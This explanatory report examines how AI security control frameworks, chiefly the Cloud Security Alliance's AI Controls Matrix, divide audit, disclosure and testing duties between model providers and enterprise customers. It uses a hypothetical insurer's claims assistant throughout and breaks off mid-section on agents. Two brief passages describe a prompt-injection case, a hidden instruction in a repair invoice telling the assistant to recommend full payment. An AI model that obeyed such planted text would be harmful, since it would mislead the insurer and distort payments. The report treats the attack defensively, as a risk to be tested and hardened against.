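# How security control frameworks divide AI obligations between model providers and enterprise customers

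## Control frameworks, the parties they name and where the division came from

A security control framework is a list of the safeguards an organisation needs to protect its computer systems and data, usually with guidance on who must operate each safeguard and how to check it. These frameworks have long covered ordinary IT and cloud computing. Since 2023, industry groups and large suppliers have been extending them to AI, where several companies often stand between the people who train a model and the people who use it at work. Much of the disagreement is about what a model provider should disclose, test and restrict, and what an enterprise that buys an AI tool should audit and monitor itself.

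### Controls, audits and attestations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *security control* as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. This means that outsiders cannot read the information, nobody can tamper with it, and the people who need it can reach it. NIST also lists a wider definition, any measure that modifies risk. The wider definition fits AI better, because a rule that staff must read a model's draft before sending it reduces risk without protecting any file.

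A typical control is a commitment to install security updates within, say, thirty days, which an auditor can check against the organisation's update records. NIST's *audit* entry defines an audit as an independent examination of records and activities to judge whether controls are adequate and whether people follow them. An organisation can audit itself (first-party), a customer can audit its supplier (second-party), or an outside firm can conduct the audit (third-party). An attestation may follow, which NIST's *attestation* entry, using wording from an international standard, defines as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that a product or organisation has met specified requirements.

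The assurance an attestation gives does not "of itself" provide contractual or other legal guarantees, according to a note in the *attestation* (2013) entry of Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary. A framework likewise binds nobody until a buyer writes it into a contract or a regulator adopts it.

Contracts are binding, but only on the companies that sign them. Microsoft's Product Terms, summarised in its *Artificial Intelligence overview*, forbid customers from circumventing the safety filters in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The terms also forbid Microsoft from training foundation models on a customer's data without permission.

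A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they have signed anything, but it may leave most of the engineering unspecified. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports how the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, compared the 247 controls in its AI Controls Matrix, a control framework for AI, with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI. The Act fully covered 50 of the controls, partly covered 112 and had no counterpart for the other 85. According to Bregkou, this is because the Act deals with matters such as transparency, risk assessment and human oversight and does not prescribe how to secure infrastructure. A company may therefore need other guidance on tasks such as managing encryption keys.

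### The parties

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) comes with separate guidelines for five kinds of organisation:

- A model provider develops, trains and distributes the models on which others build.
- An orchestrated service provider runs the platform that connects models to an enterprise's systems and governs them there.
- An application provider builds a product for end users on top of a model.
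- A cloud service provider supplies the computing infrastructure underneath.
- An AI customer uses the resulting services inside its own organisation.

These are roles, and one company can hold several of them. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, OpenAI supplies the models, while Microsoft hosts them and builds the application. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project within the standards body OASIS, divides the roles more finely and names eight. It separates the company that trains a model from the company that runs it for others, and, on the customer's side, the staff who use AI from the officers who govern it. It also classes an application developer as a provider to its own buyers and a customer of the model company, so whether a company in the middle of the chain is a "provider" or a "customer" depends on which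 party it is dealing with.

A hypothetical example makes the roles easier to distinguish. An insurer buys a claims assistant that reads the documents in a claim file, summarises them and suggests a payment for a member of staff to approve or change. An application company built the assistant on another company's model. It runs the assistant in a cloud provider's data centre and reaches the model through the same provider's AI platform. Of these companies, the insurer has a contract only with the application company.

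### The division in cloud computing

The practice of splitting security duties by layer comes from cloud computing, in which a business rents computing from a supplier instead of running its own machines. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) defines three service models by what the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents processing, storage and networks, and controls the operating systems and everything that runs on them. With platform as a service, the customer brings its own applications, and the supplier runs the operating systems and servers that they run on. With software as a service, the customer uses the supplier's application and controls at most a few settings.

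The Cloud Security Alliance (2009) had already applied the same three models to security, concluding that the lower in the stack the supplier stops, the more the customer has to secure. A customer that rents bare infrastructure must protect its operating systems, applications and content with its own administrators. A customer that buys finished software does much less of this work and relies on the contract to set the terms for service levels, compliance and liability.

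The Alliance added that a customer can transfer responsibility to a supplier, "but not necessarily accountability". It said cloud computing is about "gracefully losing control while maintaining accountability". A responsible supplier does the work, but the customer may still be accountable, meaning it has to answer for the result. Our insurer may never operate a server, but it still has to answer to a policyholder whose medical records leak from one.

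Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sums up the same split in a slogan that makes the supplier responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" it. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* also groups controls into those the customer inherits, those both sides share and those specific to the customer. The customer inherits physical security because AWS guards the buildings. Patching is shared in the sense that AWS patches the infrastructure, while the customer patches the operating systems and applications it has installed there. Zoning data within particular security environments may be the customer's responsibility alone. The split also depends on the product. A customer of AWS's S3 storage service has no operating system to patch but still has duties related to its data, such as classifying it, choosing encryption and setting permissions.

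Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* lists four things that the customer remains responsible for under every arrangement, even with finished software: its data, its endpoints (the laptops and phones people work on), its accounts and its access management.

The Alliance turned this way of thinking into an auditable list, the Cloud Controls Matrix, which it introduced in 2010 (Skoutaris, *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1*, 2025). The current version has 207 controls (Cloud Security Alliance, *Introductory Guidance to CCM*, 2026) and includes guidance on dividing duties between cloud provider and customer under each of the three service models. The AI Controls Matrix extends that list.

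### How suppliers carried it over to AI

In July 2023, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT, the Alliance published a proposal for generative AI by Vishwas Manral, who ran a security company called Precize. In *Generative AI*, Manral (2023) kept the three cloud models and added four new elements: the model, its training data, the prompts, and the "grounding", meaning the documents or records that an application gives the model to answer from. He divided responsibility for these between an AI service provider and an AI service user, which he defined as a company that uses the provider's services to build applications.

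Microsoft's guidance for customers considering AI services adds a division by layer. The bottom layer, the AI platform, holds the model and the infrastructure that runs it. Its operator has to build a safety system that filters harmful instructions going in and harmful content coming out. The middle layer, the AI application, is what people use. It may be a thin interface to the model, or it may draw on company data, plugins and other systems, and it needs its own safety system to inspect what passes between all of these and the model. The top layer, AI usage, is what people do with the application. Security here is mostly the familiar work of managing identities, devices and data, but Microsoft puts more weight than usual on staff training and acceptable-use policies because what a user types strongly influences the output.

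Microsoft's scheme generally assigns security duties to whoever performs the tasks in a layer. The table compares the customer's share under this scheme with its share under Manral's proposal.

| What the organisation buys | What Manral leaves to the AI service user | What Microsoft leaves to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure for its own model | Choosing the model, vetting training data, hosting, grounding, prompt filtering, application security | Security of the model, the data and the application; all usage duties |
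| A hosted model, through a platform | User-specific grounding, part of the prompt filtering, application security | The application with its plugins and safety system; a share of model design and tuning; all usage duties |
| Finished software | Application security, much of the prompt filtering | Training users, controlling access, setting usage policy, reviewing outputs |

In both schemes, a customer's share of responsibility shrinks as it buys more of the stack, but the schemes differ on finished software. Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the whole application stack of its Copilot products, whereas Manral leaves application security with the AI service user. This is likely because Manral's scheme names only two parties. An AI service user builds applications, which would make it the application company in the insurance case. But Manral's examples of finished software are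 products like Salesforce and ServiceNow, whose buyers, like the insurer, cannot secure the supplier's code. Microsoft's version avoids this problem because Microsoft runs both the platform and the application, but it is less useful to an insurer whose platform and application come from different firms.

Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished software, which it says demands the least responsibility and expertise from them. Microsoft sells such software, but the advice also follows from the cloud rule. An insurer with no machine-learning staff would have reason to take it, though the insurer would then see less of what it depends on than with any other option.

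### What AI adds

Cloud customers have always had to take some things on trust. The Cloud Security Alliance warned in 2009 that customers would make misguided decisions unless suppliers could readily disclose their controls. With AI, customers also cannot see the part that determines what the product does. Manral notes that buyers of finished software have no access to the model, its training or its grounding. The insurer therefore cannot inspect the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Nor can it check whether the training data included claims like its own. Some developers do publish their weights, but that helps less than publishing source code would, because an engineer cannot tell from reading the weights how the model will treat a given claim.

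Outputs also vary. CoSAI lists "probabilistic behaviors" among the features that set AI systems apart, and the claims assistant might well suggest two different payments if given the same file twice. An auditor can confirm from the records whether a server has been patched, but a test of the assistant shows only how often it answered well on the files the tester chose.

The supplier can also change the model after the sale. Microsoft keeps responsibility for what it calls model lifecycle management in its Copilot products, so the customer does not decide when a new model replaces the old one. In the insurance case, the model provider might release a new version and the application company might switch to it overnight. The suggested payments could then shift although the insurer had changed nothing, and any tests the insurer ran before buying would apply to a product it no longer has. Suppliers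 of ordinary cloud software also push updates, but a security patch is not meant to change how the product behaves. CoSAI says that in healthcare, where US regulators expect AI to be validated, an organisation cannot tell who validates a model change unless someone assigns that responsibility.

AI systems also involve more parties. The cloud model divides responsibility between one provider and one customer, as CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* points out, while an AI system may combine a model trained on third parties' data, a platform that joins several vendors' products, and agents that act on a user's behalf. Some risks affect all of these. Suppose a claimant hides a line of text in a repair invoice telling the assistant to recommend full payment. This is prompt injection, an attack through the text that a model reads. Microsoft wants the platform to filter out malicious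 inputs and the application to inspect what reaches the model. In its cloud guidance, Microsoft also holds customers accountable for mitigating prompt injection. Layered defence is sensible engineering, but if the attack succeeds, the insurer, the application company and the cloud provider can each blame the other two.

### Four views of the division

For each control, the Cloud Security Alliance marks which parties own it and gives every party its own guidelines. CoSAI holds that each component of an AI system should have exactly one accountable party. Guidance for deploying organisations often treats the risk from a tool as belonging to the enterprise that uses it, whoever built it. Supporters of legislation want the law to place duties directly on model developers, regardless of contracts further down the chain.

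## What the AI Controls Matrix asks of model providers

Some safeguards only work if several companies take part. A model provider can sign its model cryptographically, so that anyone who receives the file can confirm who made it and that nobody has altered it. But if the company that loads the file never checks the signature, an attacker can swap in a different model. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix therefore applies its model signing control to the model provider, the platform company, the application company and the cloud provider, all of which must verify the signature whenever the model is transferred.

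The Alliance gives each party its own version of a control, fitted to the part of the system that party can affect. The best argument for this approach is that no one party can do everything needed to make a system reliable. In the insurance example, the model provider can retrain the model behind the claims assistant to resist an attack, which the insurer cannot do. The application company knows which instructions and documents it feeds to the model, and only the insurer knows what a fair payment for a burst pipe looks like. The approach also makes audits fairer, because an auditor judges each company on work it is able to do.

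This works only if the versions differ in the right places and an auditor can tell whether a provider has complied. Both conditions hold for some of the controls and fail for others.

### How the matrix is built

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) contained 243 control objectives in 18 domains, or subject headings, such as human resources and incident management. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247, also in 18 domains. According to Bregkou, the matrix includes every control in the current Cloud Controls Matrix, which has 207, so about forty are additions for AI. Thirteen of these additions make up Model Security, the only domain that the Cloud Controls Matrix lacks.

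Each control in the 2025 version has five labels, according to Tripwire, a security software brand. They show whether the control concerns AI, cloud computing or both; which parties own it; which layers of the technology it touches; which stages of a model's life it covers; and which of nine threats it addresses, such as data poisoning or model theft. Tripwire gives the example of A&A-02, the control on independent assessments, which applies to all the main service roles, at every layer from the physical infrastructure to the data, throughout the model's life.

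The ownership label determines who has to do what. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) details the provider's obligations. Each entry gives the control's wording, which is the same for everybody, then shared guidance marked with the parties it applies to, and then guidance for the provider. The Alliance's companion document, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), lists the checks an auditor would run on a provider.

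Nine of the thirteen Model Security controls include guidance written specifically for the model provider. Three more give the provider only the guidance shared with other roles, and one does not apply to it. The shared guidance mentions the AI customer in only two controls, those on model failure and open models, so most of the work in this domain is for suppliers.

Bregkou also reports how much of the matrix other frameworks cover. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, fully covers 145 of the 247 controls and misses 5. NIST's AI risk framework, together with its supplement on generative AI, fully covers 18 and misses 110. Bregkou attributes this to its being a framework for thinking about risk rather than a catalogue of controls. Because these figures measure coverage of the Alliance's own list, they don't show what the other frameworks contain that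 the matrix lacks.

### What the provider has to disclose

Under control MDS-03, a provider keeps documentation for each model, usually as a model card. The implementation guidelines for the next control, MDS-04, list twelve items the documentation should contain.

| Item | What the provider records |
|---|---|
| Model description | Intended uses, target users, capabilities, known limitations |
| Example input | Sample inputs, accepted formats, restrictions on what the model can take |
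| Example output | The outputs for those samples, including errors |
| Ownership | Maintainers, responsible organisation, contact details, usage rights |
| Source information | The original model and its licence, if someone else made it; dependencies |
| Creation date | Dates of development, deployment and major updates; the review schedule |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, performance figures, benchmark results, biases found |
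| Version control | Version number, compatibility requirements, licence changes |
| Change log | Each modification, its date and its effect |
| Training data schema | How the data is structured, the type of each field, validation rules |
| Ethical considerations | Possible biases, steps taken against them, potential effect on society |
| Privacy and security concerns | How the provider protected personal data in training; known vulnerabilities; possible attacks |

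The evaluation data and the change log would probably help the insurer most. The insurer could learn from the evaluation data whether anyone had tested the model on documents resembling claims, and whether the provider ran its own benchmarks or used outside ones. It could also check the change log to see when the model last changed.

The training data schema is an odd choice because field types and required fields describe something like a spreadsheet, whereas a general language model learns mostly from running text. The insurer could not learn from a schema whether the training data included claims like its own. Other controls come closer to providing that information. The guidance for GRC-14 has the provider publish a summary of its training data in the model card. DSP-20 requires the provider to trace its data sources, but to make them available only "according to legal and regulatory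 requirements". How much a buyer learns about the sources may therefore depend on where the provider does business.

A model card is useful only if it describes the current model. Under MDS-05, the provider compares its documentation with the model at regular intervals and after certain events, such as a model update or a change to the programming interface. It reruns the example inputs, checks the outputs and reviews the published test results. The platform company and the application company share this duty, and can carry it out because rerunning an example doesn't require access to the weights. If the model behind the claims assistant changed overnight, this check should show that the card was out of date.

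The supply-chain domain also asks the provider to write documents for the next company in the chain. Under STA-04, the provider prepares a *Model Security Manifest* for application companies, explaining how it secured its data sources and training environment and how it validated the model. It also gives guidance on integrating, deploying and monitoring the model safely, and specifies how responsibilities are divided. In the Cloud Security Alliance's implementation guidelines, the provider is responsible for developing, validating and delivering the model, and the customer for integrating it securely, monitoring its use and responding to incidents. This division oversimplifies incident response, since the matrix elsewhere assigns many incident response duties to the provider.

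The manifest goes to the application company, and the insurer sees only what that company passes on. But STA-15 calls for every party to send summaries of its governance reviews downstream, so that the final customer can see the whole chain. Under the auditing guidelines for STA-04, the auditor also verifies that the provider offers guidance directly to AI customers, for instance in public documentation.

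The bill of materials required by STA-09 could be the most revealing document. It lists the model's components, training datasets and external libraries, with version numbers and licences, and flags data with known risks such as bias or copyright problems. Bregkou counts the requirement among seven AI-specific controls missing from AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. But neither the guidance nor the auditing guidelines for STA-09 mention the end customer. The guidance makes the bill available to "relevant engineering, security, and audit stakeholders", and the auditing guidelines give cloud security teams and application integrators as examples of authorised readers.

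Providers also have to give notice of changes and security incidents. STA-02 calls for a policy on notifying customers of model changes, and STA-11 calls for contracts to include notice of updates that affect performance and a procedure for reverting to an earlier version. Neither sets a notice period. A provider that warned the application company an hour before a new release would arguably comply, and the insurer might not hear until later. SEF-08 requires the provider to promptly notify customers and regulators if someone has stolen the model or altered it in ways that affect safety, and to supply evidence of the extent of the damage.

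### How the provider has to test its models

MDS-06 covers finding weaknesses in a model. The provider first studies how real attackers work, and the implementation guidelines suggest using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The provider then lists the ways someone could attack the model, such as poisoning its training data or reconstructing that data from its answers. Testers try these attacks with and without access to the model's internals. The provider scores each weakness by likelihood and impact and deals with the worst first.

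The guidelines call for a report on this work at least once a year and a review of the model's security at least every six months. Some models change more often than that, which the auditing guidelines partly address by having the auditor check that the provider updates its analysis when a model changes or new attacks appear. The auditor also checks that there is a way to share the findings with downstream companies, including customers.

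The next control, MDS-07, covers hardening, which means making the model more resistant to the attacks found. The provider can add examples of attacks to the training data so that the model learns to withstand them. It can use differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to keep anyone from recovering an individual's record from the model. It also writes system prompts, standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's text.

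Hardening can reduce a model's performance. A model trained to distrust instructions inside documents might resist the claimant who hides a demand for full payment in a repair invoice, but it might also ignore a genuine note from the insurer's own surveyor. Auditors therefore check that the provider has documented and approved any loss of performance, and that it has told the platform and application companies what it did to harden the model. Neither set of guidelines gives a pass mark, such as the share of attacks that a model must resist, so two providers could both satisfy MDS-07 even if one's model resists far more attacks than the other's.

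After release, MDS-10 requires continuous monitoring for sudden or unexpected changes in the model's predictions. The provider chooses the metrics and may retrain the model if they worsen. The application company also monitors performance and revises its prompts. Sharing this control is useful because the application company may notice problems that the provider misses. If the claims assistant started suggesting payments ten per cent too high after a winter of storms, an application company that tracked suggested payments could notice within days, while a provider watching averages across thousands of customers might see nothing.

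All this testing could take place inside the provider. The main independent check is A&A-02, which requires an assessment at least once a year, and A&A-03 adds assessments after significant changes. However, the Cloud Security Alliance requires only that assessors be independent of the teams that develop and operate the system, so a provider's internal audit department could qualify. The auditing guidelines tell the auditor to obtain outside attestation reports, but only "if available".

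The example reports are SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. The first two cover how a company protects information, and the third covers how it manages AI. None of them measures how well a particular model resists attack. The implementation guidelines include adversarial testing in the assessment "where applicable", so a provider could argue that it doesn't apply. A provider might pass its yearly assessment based on its networks and procedures without any outsider having tried to make the model misbehave.

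The governance domain adds evaluations that are less about security. Under GRC-10, the provider assesses a model's likely ethical, social and legal effects during development and keeps a separate assessment for each version. Under GRC-11, it tests for bias, for example by comparing false positive rates between groups of people, and includes the results in its criteria for releasing a model. The guidelines list several fairness measures, and the provider chooses among them and sets the threshold.

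### When the provider has to hold a model back

Several controls require a provider to withdraw or limit a model, mostly after something has gone wrong. Under MDS-02, the provider scans model files for vulnerabilities and attacks at each stage of the model's life and whenever the model changes hands. If a scan finds a critical problem, the provider immediately quarantines the model, taking it out of production if necessary, and investigates. If the problem is less serious, the provider may limit where the model runs until the investigation ends. Applications that depend on the model can revert to an earlier version that passed its scan.

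SEF-03 extends this to the model's behaviour. The provider needs procedures for rolling back and quarantining a model that shows signs of compromise or malfunction, and the implementation guidelines give harmful or unintended outputs as an example. Under SEF-04, the provider must also rehearse its response, including rollback, retraining and temporary suspension.

If the provider suspends a bad model, the insurer is protected from it, but the assistant stops working and claims pile up. Under MDS-11, the platform and application companies should keep other models ready and switch to them when one fails, though the insurer might never have tested the replacement.

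Usage limits apply before anything has gone wrong. GRC-09 requires an acceptable use policy. The guidelines suggest that it name prohibited uses, such as surveillance or deepfakes, and high-risk uses that need approval first. A provider enforces the policy by filtering the model's inputs and outputs or by controlling access to the model, and can suspend users who break the rules. Under STA-11, the contract lists the prohibited applications, and under STA-10, the provider watches for misuse by the companies it supplies.

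None of these controls requires a provider to withhold a model because of what it can do. If tests showed that a new model could help an amateur break into a power station's computers, the provider would have to document the potential for misuse, describe its mitigations in the model card and forbid that use in its policy, but it could then release the model. None of the fifteen governance controls sets a capability threshold. The data controls from DSP-14 to DSP-24 cover how the provider handles data, including its location, retention, origin and protection against poisoning, and do not restrict release based on capability either.

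Two governance controls could still lead to a refusal. Under GRC-12, the provider brings its deployment plans to an ethics committee that can approve a system, reject it or demand changes. The guidance for GRC-15 adds a formal review committee to approve models before they go into production "in regulated or high-impact domains". This second review depends on the field in which the model will be used, so a very capable general-purpose model might not need it. The provider appoints both committees, and nothing requires their members to reject a model at any particular point.

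One control outside the governance domain, AIS-11 on security boundaries for agents, does concern what a model can do. Under its auditing guidelines, the auditor determines whether the model can plan actions or call other software, and then inspects its guardrails, such as its refusal of certain requests. A capable model needs better boundaries under this control, but the provider may still release it.

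The Cloud Security Alliance is working on controls for more extreme risks. Its *Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) announced an extension of the matrix with new controls "where critical gaps exist", on subjects including limits on autonomy, governance of tools, and containment. An expert group started work in June 2026. According to the project page, drafting continues into 2027, when pilot audits of real organisations will test the controls, and the group aims to finish in December 2027. The announced subjects mostly concern what a system may do once it is running, and it is unclear whether the annex will also include a threshold for release.

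### How closely duties follow access

MDS-07 is the clearest case of the matrix assigning a duty based on what each party can access. The implementation guidelines mark shared guidance as "Not Applicable", explaining that hardening requires access to the model's files and weights. The application company and the insurer don't have that access, so the provider alone is responsible for hardening.

MDS-12 covers the risks of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The model provider's entry is "Not Applicable", and the platform company, the application company and the AI customer do the assessment instead. This makes some sense, because a company that downloads a model runs its own copy, which the original provider can't patch or recall.

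The principle is sound, but the Alliance applies it unevenly. The provider's list for MDS-07 begins with system prompts, which an application company can write without access to the weights. The definition of a model provider also includes companies that fine-tune models. A company that downloads an open model, fine-tunes it and distributes the result has good reason to assess the original model, but MDS-12 gives it no obligations as a model provider.

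The auditing guidelines contradict the exemption. They list six checks on the provider for MDS-12, including whether it has a method for assessing the risks of open weights, tests for those risks and gives downstream users guidance on safe use. A provider could follow the implementation guidelines exactly and fail all six. The implementation guidelines seem to treat the control as covering the risk a company takes on by adopting an open model, while the auditing guidelines seem to apply it to the risk a company creates by releasing one. The auditors' version makes more sense, because the company that trained a model knows the most about it and has one chance to act before the weights are public.

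MDS-11, on model failure, has a similar mismatch. The implementation guidelines make the provider responsible only for defining service levels, and leave backup models to the platform and application companies. But the auditors' list has seven checks for the provider, including whether it offers several versions of a model as backups and has tested how they behave together.

Some of the guidelines for model providers were plainly not written for them. The provider's entry for GRC-01, the first governance control, is labelled for application providers, platform companies and customers, and calls for a policy "aligned with the provider's guidelines". Under DSP-21, on data poisoning, every party, including the model provider, is to report unusual model behaviour to the model provider. In the auditing guidelines, the provider's checks for MDS-13, on safe file formats, describe the platform company's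 responsibilities, and the first check for SEF-02 concerns the application company's policies.

These look like editing errors that the Alliance could fix quickly. They matter more here than in a framework with one text for everyone, because the main benefit of this approach is guidance tailored to each role. When the guidance names the wrong party, an auditor has to guess what the right party is required to do.

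### What an auditor can check

Some of the matrix's controls set a minimum frequency, such as once a year, while others use words like "regularly". The table compares the wording of six controls with the Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for them.

| Control | What the wording requires | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| MDS-08, model integrity | Comparing the model's digital fingerprint with the original at least once a year and after any change of hands | Procedures for yearly checks; confirmation of a check after each transfer |
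| A&A-02, independent assessment | An assessment at least once a year | Yearly audits, their scope, and whether the provider fixed earlier findings |
| MDS-01, training pipeline | Security measures that the provider regularly reviews and updates | Evidence of regular reviews and updates |
| MDS-02, file scanning | Scans at each stage and handover, with regular review of the process | Whether the frequency of scans fits the provider's risk appetite or best practice |
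| MDS-04, documentation | Baseline requirements for model documentation | Whether a process for standard documentation exists; yearly validation of the data |
| MDS-07, hardening | Measures against the attacks identified earlier | Test results confirming that the measures work |

MDS-08 is easy to audit. The auditor checks whether the provider has a record of the comparison from the past year, and two auditors would reach the same answer. MDS-01 is harder to audit because the auditor's instruction mostly repeats the control's wording. A provider that reviewed its training pipeline every three years could say that it did so regularly, and an auditor who objected would have no specific interval to cite unless the provider's own policy set one.

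MDS-02 has a related problem. Each organisation sets its own risk appetite, meaning the amount of risk it is willing to accept, so a provider with a large appetite could scan its deployed models rarely and still meet the standard. The alternative test, best practice, is stricter only if auditors agree on what best practice is.

The audit does not always cover the detail in the guidelines either. The twelve documentation items are guidance on how to meet MDS-04, which itself requires only that the provider set some baseline, and the auditor's checks for MDS-04 do not repeat the list. Under MDS-03, an auditor examines a sample of model cards for completeness and accuracy, but a provider could argue that a card is complete if it meets the provider's own baseline. A buyer who wants all twelve items would do better to require them in the contract.

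The Alliance could have set a minimum frequency for reviews of the training pipeline and let riskier providers do more. It wrote "at least annually" into dozens of other controls, including the one on supply-chain contracts. Loose wording does have some merit, because the matrix has to suit both a start-up that fine-tunes one small model and a company that trains the largest ones. A fixed interval short enough for the large company could waste the start-up's money. The Alliance also tells auditors to use professional judgment because the technology changes quickly.

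Numbers alone would not be enough, since a provider can hold a review on schedule and learn nothing from it. MDS-07 is better on this point because the auditor checks whether the hardening worked. For SEF-04, the auditor confirms that the provider held its incident exercises, kept records and updated its plans, and a tabletop discussion can be enough. When it announced its annex, the Cloud Security Alliance complained that many existing controls in traditional risk frameworks are "too abstract to validate" and proposed that organisations instead demonstrate their kill switches and rollback mechanisms working under pressure.

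## What the AI Controls Matrix has customers audit

An insurer that buys a claims assistant can choose the supplier, negotiate the contract, decide which staff may use the tool, and review its inputs and outputs, but it can't retrain the model or scan the model's files. Most of the customer's duties in the AI Controls Matrix come from what it can control. The insurer checks its suppliers' evidence and monitors its own staff and systems, and an auditor checks that it has done so.

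It makes sense to give customers this work, even though they know the least about the model, because they can find problems that their suppliers can't see. If a claims handler pastes a policyholder's medical report into a free chatbot, none of the insurer's suppliers will see it. The model provider also won't know that former employees still have logins to the claims assistant.

### Two documents for one customer

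The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a pair of documents for customers, as it does for model providers: *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026). A customer that followed the implementation guidelines would often fail the audit.

The clearest example is A&A-02, the yearly independent assessment. The implementation guidelines give the customer only one task of its own, which is to review the provider's assessments, look for gaps that affect its use and raise any concerns. But the auditor first confirms that the organisation does "not solely rely on provider audits", so an insurer that did only what the guidelines suggest would fail that first check.

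The auditors' version is better because an assessor examining the application company looks at that company's servers and procedures, not at how the insurer has set up its user accounts or what its handlers type.

The gap is wider in the Model Security domain. The implementation guidelines mark ten of its thirteen controls "Not Applicable" to customers, while the auditing guidelines list checks on the customer for all thirteen. A customer preparing for an audit should probably work from the auditing guidelines, though the Cloud Security Alliance's peer-review notice describes the auditing steps as "not exhaustive or prescriptive by nature".

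### Auditing the customer's own use

The yearly assessment covers how the customer configures its AI services, manages its suppliers and applies the shared responsibility model. The people who run the AI systems must not control the assessment, so a board committee or similar body oversees it. So the insurer's head of claims, who wanted the assistant, shouldn't pick the assessor or set the scope.

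The assessor doesn't have to examine every tool every year. The auditor looks for evidence that outside services and internal practices come into scope "at regular intervals", and under A&A-03 the schedule should reflect the risk of each use. The claims assistant should be audited every year because it reads medical records and influences payments, while a tool that tidies up meeting notes could be audited less often.

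A&A-03 also calls for new assessments after significant changes, and the auditor interviews staff about how they respond when a provider updates or retrains its model. Neither document defines "significant". An insurer that didn't count model updates as significant could rely on a January assessment until the following January, even if the application company switched models twice during the year.

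A&A-06 covers what happens after an audit finds a problem. The auditor checks whether vendors are required to show evidence that they fixed it, and under the implementation guidelines, the customer confirms that the fix addresses the risk to its own use. Suppose an assessor finds that too many of the application company's employees can open uploaded documents. The company removes its engineers' access and closes the finding, but its support staff can still read the insurer's claim files. The insurer would miss this if it only checked that the finding was closed.

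When a fix has to wait, the auditor looks for a formal customer process for accepting the risk, so that someone at the insurer has decided to leave the weakness in place for now.

### Checking the suppliers

The auditing guidelines deal best with the customer's lack of access in MDS-01, the control on training pipeline security. They label the control "Not Directly Applicable" and have the customer do due diligence instead. The auditor reviews the contracts for security clauses, looks at how the customer assessed its suppliers' certifications and audit reports, and checks for a plan to review the provider periodically. If the insurer had fine-tuned the model itself, the auditor would also examine the insurer's training process.

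The customer should require documented evidence, such as certifications or third-party assessments, "rather than self-attestation". It should also check whether adversarial testing reports cover the relevant attacks and use recognised methods. The insurer may ask for a test that the provider's yearly assessment did not have to include.

Other controls allow weaker evidence. Under STA-01, the auditor reviews the customer's supplier assessments, and one accepted example is the CAIQ, a questionnaire that a supplier answers about itself. The AI version has 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). Under the implementation guidelines for TVM-02, customers require suppliers to attest to having malware protection. Some self-attestation is reasonable, since outside audits of every answer would cost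 more than many AI tools are worth. It is sensible to insist on stronger evidence for training security, because the insurer has no other way to check it.

MDS-01 also requires customers to demand a model change log that records version updates, changes to data or architecture, the reasons for them and the risks. The customer should write this requirement into its contract. The insurer uses the log mainly to decide when to test the assistant again, so a log that arrives a month late is much less useful.

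#### Agreeing who does what

Controls STA-02 to STA-07 cover the documents that divide security duties between a customer and its suppliers. The customer should:

- obtain a statement of responsibilities from each relevant provider and formally accept it;
- store it where staff can track versions, and query anything unclear;
- review it at least once a year and after major service changes;
- carry out its own share, which the auditor tests by looking at matters such as user access, the handling of access keys and staff training.

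Formal acceptance is probably the most useful step, since it stops the insurer from claiming later that it didn't know a task was its own. It is also risky, because an insurer that accepts the document without reading it carefully may take on work it cannot do.

STA-02 uses the abbreviation SSRM for "Shared Security Responsibility Model", but the implementation guidelines for the same control expand it as "Supply Chain Security Risk Management". A customer that followed the second meaning could write a thorough policy on choosing suppliers without settling who is responsible for what.

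Under the auditing guidelines, the customer collects these statements from cloud, model, platform and application companies. Our insurer has a contract only with the application company, so it would depend on published documents or whatever that company passed along. The Cloud Security Alliance is more realistic in its implementation guidelines for STA-15, where it tells customers not to try to assess every supplier in the chain. Instead, the customer reviews an "Application Assurance Report" from the application company, examines how that company vets its own suppliers, and spot-checks key evidence, such as parts of the model provider's security manifest.

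The matrix's documents for different parties do not always match. Under STA-09, the customer should request a bill of materials during procurement, and its auditor checks that the customer's security and compliance staff can see it. But the model provider's guidelines for this control leave out the end customer, so the customer will have to secure the bill of materials by contract.

STA-11 lists ten subjects that a service agreement must cover, including change management, logging, incident communication and the right to audit. Under STA-14, the auditor also examines whether the supplier has given the customer a right to assess the supplier's partners. This would let the insurer assess the model provider, if the application company could get the provider to agree. Suppliers may refuse such terms, but the auditor can still check whether the insurer asked for them.

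### Monitoring prompts, tools and agents

Under LOG-15 and LOG-16, the customer logs everything that goes into the AI system and everything that comes out. The input log includes prompts and documents, along with details such as the user's role and the intended use. It also covers indirect inputs that reach the model through other software, such as a hidden instruction in a repair invoice. The output log includes the model version and enough context to trace any action that followed.

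The most valuable check in LOG-16 for the insurer may be the one on changes in output behaviour. If suggested payments rose after a model update, the insurer could compare outputs from before and after the update. But the application company runs the assistant, so the insurer would need that company to supply the logs.

Logs of the approved assistant don't cover tools the insurer is unaware of. Under AIS-06, the auditor inspects the process for detecting shadow AI (tools that staff use without approval) and confirms that the deployment policy also covers internal bots and plug-ins. The implementation guidelines for STA-08 include tools that employees bought themselves in the supplier inventory. An auditor could check the inventory against network records and expense claims, since a list based only on what staff report will miss the tools they would rather not disclose.

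AIS-11 covers agents. The auditor checks that the customer:

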